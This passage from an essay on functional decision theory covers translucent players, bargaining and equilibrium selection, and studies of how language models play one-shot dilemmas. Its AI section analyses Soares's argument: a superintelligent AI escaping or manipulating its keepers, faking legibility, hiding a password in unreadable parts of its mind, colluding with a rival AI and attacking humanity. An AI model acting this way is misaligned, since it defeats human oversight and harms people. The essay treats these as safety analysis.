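One can suppose that other players might detect a player's change of plan, instead of measuring how similar the players are. Halpern and Pass (2013) call such players *translucent* in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. In their example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Each must discuss the decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm expects its rival to sue on hearing that it plans to sue, even a modest chance of a leak can deter it.

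The same reasoning works with the running payoffs. Suppose Ana and the human both plan to cooperate, and she believes that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability ε and defect too. Her calculation is then the same as for the similarity *b*, so she should cooperate if ε is above 0.5.

Halpern and Pass's main theorem identifies which strategies translucent players can rationally choose. It assumes that each player is rational, believes that the other would remain rational even if she changed her own strategy, believes that the other believes the same about her, and so on. The strategies that fit these assumptions are those left after repeatedly removing every *minimax dominated* strategy. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative.

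Cooperation passes this test in every prisoner's dilemma. Its best payoff here is 7, while defection could yield as little as 4. But defection also passes, since it could yield 10 and cooperation could yield as little as 1. So the theorem allows Ana to cooperate if she has suitable beliefs about how the human would respond, but it gives her no reason to hold those beliefs. If she believes he would not respond at all, the theory reduces to the standard one and she defects.

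Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. They consider a player who intends to cooperate, thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β, and thinks that the other would detect a switch to defection with probability α and respond by defecting. With the running payoffs, this player expects:

- Cooperating: 1 + 6β
- Defecting: 4 + 6β(1 − α)

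Cooperating is better if αβ is above 0.5, so αβ is this player's estimate of d. To prefer cooperating, a player who expects cooperation 80% of the time would have to think the other player had more than a 62.5% chance of noticing a change of plan.

That is far more than strangers seem able to notice, and players in anonymous experiments cannot observe each other at all. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can often tell what they intend to do. They also cite evidence that people overestimate how visible their feelings and lies are. Their explanation does not depend on whether the other player would really respond.

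It does matter for Ana. A human who wrongly thinks she can see through him may cooperate out of fear of being caught, but his cooperation, like Clara's, would not depend on whether Ana cooperates. Partial visibility gives Ana a reason to cooperate only if the human can see enough of *her* and would act on what he saw.

### Too many equilibria

These results show that cooperation can be stable, but most of them also show that many other outcomes can be. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, just as two FairBots do. *Translucent Players* (2014), an earlier version of Capraro and Halpern's paper, finds that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria between translucent players. In the threshold example, two players who choose thresholds of 0 or less always defect, and neither can gain by changing alone.

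Some equilibria also favor one player. Suppose that three outcomes each have a probability of one third: both players cooperate, both defect, or Ana defects while the human cooperates. This is a dependency equilibrium in which Ana expects 7 and the human expects 4, so she gets all the benefit of their dependence. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem also allows an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. With the same payoffs, the first player expects 5 and the second expects 8.

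Players who aim at different equilibria may not cooperate at all. Two players with a threshold of 0.4 would each cooperate 40% of the time and get 5.2, and two with a threshold of 1 would get 7. But if Ana chooses 1 and the human chooses 0.4, the gap between their thresholds is 0.6. She then cooperates 40% of the time and he never does, so she gets 2.8, which is less than she would get by always defecting.

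FDT does not settle which equilibrium Ana should aim at. To apply it, she needs to know how the human's choice would vary with her output, and this differs between equilibria. She could add a rule that excludes any equilibrium that is worse for both players than another. Spohn and colleagues note that this rule would select cooperation from the symmetric dependency equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, but they leave open how to choose when several equilibria satisfy it.

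Symmetry narrows the choice further. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in games like the running one, any equilibrium that is best for both players gives them equal payoffs. This holds if the measure of difference treats the players alike, never rates another policy as closer than a copy, and reveals little when the policies are far apart. The proof relies on the player with the smaller payoff being able to submit a copy of the other's policy instead. A human cannot copy Ana's policy without knowing it, and the theorem does not apply if the game offers the two players different payoffs.

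### Bargaining over the gains

Copies in the running game have nothing to negotiate. If Ana decided to hold out for a larger share, her copy would do the same, so she only has to find the choice that is best for both. Players who reason differently can make different demands, so even if each would cooperate on some terms, they still have to bargain over which terms to adopt.

This is clearer when the payoffs are unequal. Suppose Ana still loses 3 points by cooperating and her opponent, Ivo, gains 6, but when Ivo cooperates, he loses only 1 point and Ana gains 4.

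| | Ivo cooperates | Ivo defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 5, 9 | 1, 10 |
| **Ana defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma for both of them, but mutual cooperation raises Ana's payoff by only 1 point and Ivo's by 5. Ana should cooperate only if Ivo's dependence d is above 3/4, whereas he should cooperate if hers is above 1/6.

Ana might object that she is doing most of the work for the smaller share of the benefit. She could propose that Ivo always cooperate and that she cooperate only sometimes. Several such deals are better for both of them than mutual defection, and each can be justified by some principle.

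| How often Ana cooperates | Ana gets | Ivo gets | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 9 | Make the total as large as possible |
| 75% of the time | 5.75 | 7.5 | Make the product of the two gains as large as possible |
| 56% of the time | 6.33 | 6.33 | Give both players the same gain |

The second principle is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Unlike the other two, it does not require comparing Ana's points with Ivo's, which is an advantage because utilities have no common scale. But a human opponent may never have heard of it, and may think the obviously fair outcome is equal gains, or simply mutual cooperation.

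Dependence between the players' choices does not remove the disagreement. Spohn and colleagues discuss a small version of the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes to split $4 either 3–1 or 2–2 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The only Nash equilibrium they find is the 3–1 split. The 2–2 split is also a dependency equilibrium if the second player is likely enough to reject the 3–1 offer. In a larger version with more possible splits, every split would be a dependency equilibrium.

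If Ivo can predict Ana, what she would accept affects what he asks for. If he foresees that she would settle for 5 rather than fall back to 4, he has no reason to offer more. If he foresees that she would refuse anything less than 6.33, he does better by agreeing, since he also gets 6.33 instead of 4. This gives an FDT agent a reason to refuse poor offers that a CDT agent would accept once made. But Ivo may be equally determined to refuse anything below 7.5, in which case both defect and get 4. To know how firm to be, Ana would have to know how his demands would change if hers did, and in a one-shot game without communication she has to work this out before either makes an offer.

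## Applying the method to an AI that faces human beings

The people who have argued most about FDT and human opponents have usually had in mind a very capable AI that follows FDT but has goals of its own, and that can either take everything for itself or leave humanity a share. Some people who know the theory expect the AI to leave a share, because FDT agents are known for cooperating. Ana's method applies here too, with the AI in her place and humanity in the stranger's.

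### Why FDT does not make an AI generous

Soares argues against this expectation in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He is responding to suggestions like Will Eden's that a *paperclip maximizer*, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. The paperclip maximizer is a standard example of an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare. Soares uses "logical decision theory" to mean whatever the finished version of FDT turns out to be.

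He begins with a parable in which a being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, and lets an agent take either or both. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, Omicron filled the first box without regard to what the agent would do. The agent follows logical decision theory and takes both boxes, since leaving the second would cost it $1,000. This astonishes a CDT agent, who had heard that agents following logical decision theory take only one box.

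A paperclip maximizer that follows FDT cooperates with another FDT agent in a one-shot dilemma because doing so gets it more paperclips. It would give humans something only if that also got it more paperclips than it would otherwise have.

The AI also defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, as Ana does against Clara. But Soares allows an exception. Suppose 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 7 in every game. An agent that exploits rocks gets 10 against each rock and 4 against everyone else, an average of 4.6. Cooperating with rocks is the better policy if more than half of all opponents defect against agents that exploit rocks.

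Soares doubts that an AI would be in such a world, because opponents count in proportion to what they can offer. He regards humans who release an AI without knowing what it will do as rocks that control half of the reachable universe, and he does not expect all the disapproving aliens together to offer that much. A commenter finds this less obvious, because civilisations whose goals conflict only slightly with the AI's might be able to offer it a great deal while giving up little themselves.

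### Whether the decision to release the AI depends on the AI

Humans seem to have something to bargain with while the AI is still under their control. Suppose its keepers will release it if it will later spend half of the reachable universe on what they value. Soares thinks the AI would in reality break out or manipulate them, but he sets this aside to see whether the bargain could work.

Let r be the probability that the keepers release the AI if its procedure outputs "pay", and s the probability that they release it if the output is "keep everything". The share of the universe that the AI can expect is:

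- Paying: r/2
- Keeping everything: s

So functional decision theory recommends paying only if the keepers are more than twice as likely to release an AI that would pay as one that would not. Ana's condition for returning a neighbour's help had the same form.

Soares imagines keepers who look through the AI's code without fully understanding it and estimate a one-half chance that it will give them half the universe. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than what they would get from the next AI, so they release it. But they would have released it whatever it was going to do, so r and s are equal, and the AI gets twice as much by keeping everything.

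To do better, the keepers would have to distinguish this AI from one that looks the same to them but would betray them. The AI has a reason to make itself understandable to people who can do this, but an even stronger reason to *seem* understandable, because it keeps the whole universe if it fools them. Soares adds that it could hide a password in a part of its mind that humans cannot read, and cooperate only with partners who can read it. Programs can cooperate when they read each other's code, but here only one side would read the other's.

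Humans who could understand an AI that well would hardly need to bargain with it. Soares thinks they could use most of that understanding to build an AI that pursued human values unconditionally.

Another AI might also outbid the humans. One commenter supposes that the next AI people are likely to release wants staples. The paperclip maximizer could turn down the humans' offer of half the universe, on the understanding that the staple maximizer, once released, will turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs would gain, and the humans would get nothing.

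Soares also considers whether humans could create a dependence afterwards. They might promise that, if they get half the universe, they will run many copies of the AI and reward the generous ones with 1% of the universe. The AI would then get 51% by being generous. If it took everything, it would get 100%, and nobody would be left to run the copies. He expects threats to fail as well, because an agent that gave in to them would attract more.

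### Asking for a much smaller share

A commenter on Soares's post agrees that decision theory will not win humans a large part of the universe, but objects that Soares spends most of his time refuting this easily refuted idea. The commenter thinks it somewhat likely that an AI with alien goals would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Even such an AI might kill a huge number of people in a conflict or in its hurry to stay ahead of rivals.

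The size of the share does matter. If humans ask for a fraction f, the AI does better by paying when

(1 − f)r > s

r has to be twice s for half of the universe, but only about one part in a million larger than s for a millionth of it.

Soares estimates that the AI, to refuse even a single star system, would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence that the keepers' decision did not depend on its choice. That would leave a chance of roughly one in 4 × 10²² that it was wrong. He thinks a superintelligence could become that certain by scanning brains and checking what the keepers had examined, if they really had looked in the wrong place.

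The disagreement depends on how much the AI can find out about its keepers. Suppose one in a thousand groups of keepers can predict exactly what an AI will do, and the others toss a coin. An AI that never learned which kind it had faced would give up to 0.2% of the universe, because r would be 0.5005 and s would be 0.4995. If it can learn this later, it does better with a policy of giving a share only to keepers who could predict it. The other 999 groups then get nothing, even though the average d across all the groups is above zero.

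Soares argues that the AI has to ask whether its own keepers, looking at its code, would have decided differently if that code had led to a different choice. People might be fairly good at telling safe AIs from dangerous ones in general, but, as with the predictor who relied on eye colour, a good overall record doesn't establish that the decision depends on this AI's choice.

### The argument about building an unaligned AI

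Another commenter traces the view that Soares attacks back to Yudkowsky, who argued in an early discussion that smart players should cooperate even in rounds that nobody else will hear about, because less smart players would foresee that they planned to defect in those rounds. The commenter, who disagreed at the time, thinks this implies that humans and such a player can both cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. If nobody could work out how to give a superintelligence human values, humanity could then "cooperate" by building one anyway, and it would "cooperate" by treating people well.

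Yudkowsky replies that he doubts he ever called such agents friendly, as opposed to good at coordinating with each other, "and not so with us". By less smart players he meant ones who could not compute certain pseudorandom numbers but could otherwise simulate other players faithfully, which humans cannot do. The commenter then quotes a later remark where Yudkowsky was clearly discussing a game between a smart player and a human. The remark supports the commenter's account of the history, but it also includes the condition that humans fail to meet. In it, Yudkowsky warned that someone who misjudges what the smart player computes will suffer for it, because that person's action is "not in fact dependent on the output of their computation".

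A further reply in the thread argues that the case for building the AI works only if humans made their decision to build it conditional on its cooperating, which they have no means of doing. An AI whose makers would have built it anyway is facing an unconditional cooperator, so FDT recommends defecting. The first commenter answers that a prisoner's dilemma does not require players to condition on each other's strategies, and that the game was designed to prevent it. This is correct as a definition, but it does not make the AI any more likely to cooperate. Unless humans can predict the AI, any dependence between their decision and the AI's would have to come from shared reasoning, and no one in the exchange claims that humans reason the way a superintelligence does.

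Emil's choice depended on Ana's because he could predict her and would act on the prediction, which gave d = g(2a − 1). For humanity, g is the probability that people would hold back an AI they expected to betray them, and a is how accurately they can predict what it will do. Developers who foresaw the betrayal but released the AI anyway because a competitor was close behind would be like Fay, who predicts perfectly and cooperates regardless. Developers who would hold the AI back but cannot tell whether it will betray them are conditional cooperators who guess.

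Soares expects humanity to fail on both counts. Even a moderately careful world might not do well enough. If 80% of developers would hold back an AI they thought treacherous, and those developers judged correctly 60% of the time, d would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the other 20% released every AI, an honest AI would have a 68% chance of release and a treacherous one 52%. That ratio is about 1.3 to one, far from the two to one needed to win half of the universe.

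One commenter hopes for help from an updateless theory in which the agent reasons from a point before it knows which agent it is, which is further back than FDT usually goes. An AI reasoning this way might give weight to human interests because it could have turned out to be one of the humans. The commenter admits the idea could be crazy. If it worked, it would do so by changing whose payoffs the AI counts, since human choices would depend on the AI's no more than before.

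### Changing the payoffs through legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for peace between humans and AIs without relying on any such dependence. They model humanity and a single AI with conflicting goals as two players. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AI is strong enough to win a conflict but not so strong that humans have no chance. The payoffs are only illustrative, with humanity's first:

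| | AI ignores humanity | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity ignores the AI** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humanity attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking earns a player 2,000 more than peace if the other player is peaceful and 1,000 more if the other attacks, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. For an FDT agent, peace would be better only if the probability that the other player's choice matches its own were above 5,000/7,000, or about 0.71.

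Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. People and AIs could then trade, and either side would lose the benefits of trade by attacking the other. Like repeated play or an enforceable fine, this would change each side's payoffs.

Suppose trade adds 3,000 to what each side gets from peace. Mutual peace is then worth 6,000 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so it becomes an equilibrium. Neither side has to reason like the other or inspect the other's reasoning, and a CDT agent would have as much reason to keep the peace as an FDT agent.

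The game is now a stag hunt, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Peace also requires both sides to gain enough from trade. If trade were worth 3,000 to humanity but only 1,000 to the AI, attacking would still be the AI's best choice whatever humanity did, and humanity, foreseeing this, would attack as well. Rights are therefore most useful while AIs still need things that people can supply. The paperclip maximizer in Soares's post would have little reason to trade with humans once it could take what it wanted.

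### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can see how actual AI systems handle these questions by testing language models. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a study based on questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a later forum post, the study found that models were more likely to take only one box if they reasoned better about decision theory and scored higher on general tests of ability. The post also presents new answers from models that were current in early 2026. As its title indicates, all the major ones took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion. FDT recommends both choices, but so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence.

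Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since produced DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. In Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, more capable models again had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

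These attitudes are limited evidence of whether a model follows FDT. Emery Cooper, who worked with Oesterheld on the earlier questions, examined 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT's answer. By her count, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them. A model that agrees with EDT on most of these questions could therefore be following either theory, though only FDT recommends ignoring a correlation that does not come from shared reasoning or prediction.

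Training can also shift a model's attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 moved towards CDT after reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards. This is the opposite of what one might expect from practice against a twin. It may be because two copies of a model sometimes give different answers, since their outputs are partly random. If one copy defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the highest payoff, and training then strengthens defection.

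### How models play against copies, other models and humans

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot dilemma, both with a similarity score and without any mention of similarity. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, whatever it was told. FDT recommends defecting against an unknown opponent when there is no evidence of dependence, but CDT also recommends it.

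The models differed more clearly at high similarity scores. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told that the other player's decision-making was 100% similar to its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Both models reasoned that an identical player would also notice that defecting is dominant and would therefore defect too. They used the similarity to predict the other player's choice and then held that choice fixed, as a CDT agent does.

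Other models calculated the similarity above which cooperating was better. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Gemini 3 Flash put this threshold at 50%. Kundu and colleagues then increased the benefit that cooperating gave the other player, which lowered the threshold to about 20% and then to about 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B now almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%.

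The models' written reasoning suggests that they did not cooperate out of kindness. When another language model sorted their arguments into categories, self-interest appeared throughout, with little concern for the players' combined payoff. Arguments from the symmetry between the players became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. If this reasoning is a fair guide to their choices, the models cooperate for Ben's reason rather than Clara's.

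The models were less reliable when they had to judge similarity themselves. One of the question sets Kundu and colleagues used was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers often differed. When the researchers based the similarity scores on how often these answers matched, the models averaged 1.02 points in the dilemma, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. When each model read another's answers and explanations and rated the similarity itself, the average was 1.62. The models had rated one another as much more similar than their answers were. An AI that made the same mistake about a human would cooperate without the dependence between their decisions that FDT requires.

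Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, investigated whether models favour copies of themselves because they are copies. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven models, a stranger whose choices were correlated with the model's received as much cooperation as a correlated copy. The models were responding to the expected match, not the other player's identity. FDT also ignores identity, but it requires a particular explanation for the match. The same instruction to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions, which is less surprising given how much people disagree about what rationality requires here.

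In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), Araujo and Uhlig had models play the ultimatum game as proposer and as responder, with different stakes and against either a human or an AI. Behaviour varied between models but was predictable from the stakes and the types of player. This doesn't show that the models distinguish humans from AIs for FDT's reason. A model might offer a human more, for example, because it predicts that people will reject unfair offers.

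Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired models with people as well as with other models. The models did particularly well in games in the prisoner's dilemma family. But the players played each other for several rounds, which gives even a CDT agent a reason to cooperate.

To test whether a model treats humans the way FDT recommends, researchers would have to give it the same one-shot dilemma against a copy, against a human who reasons as it does, and against a human who usually makes the same choice for unrelated reasons. A model that followed FDT would cooperate with the first two and defect against the third.
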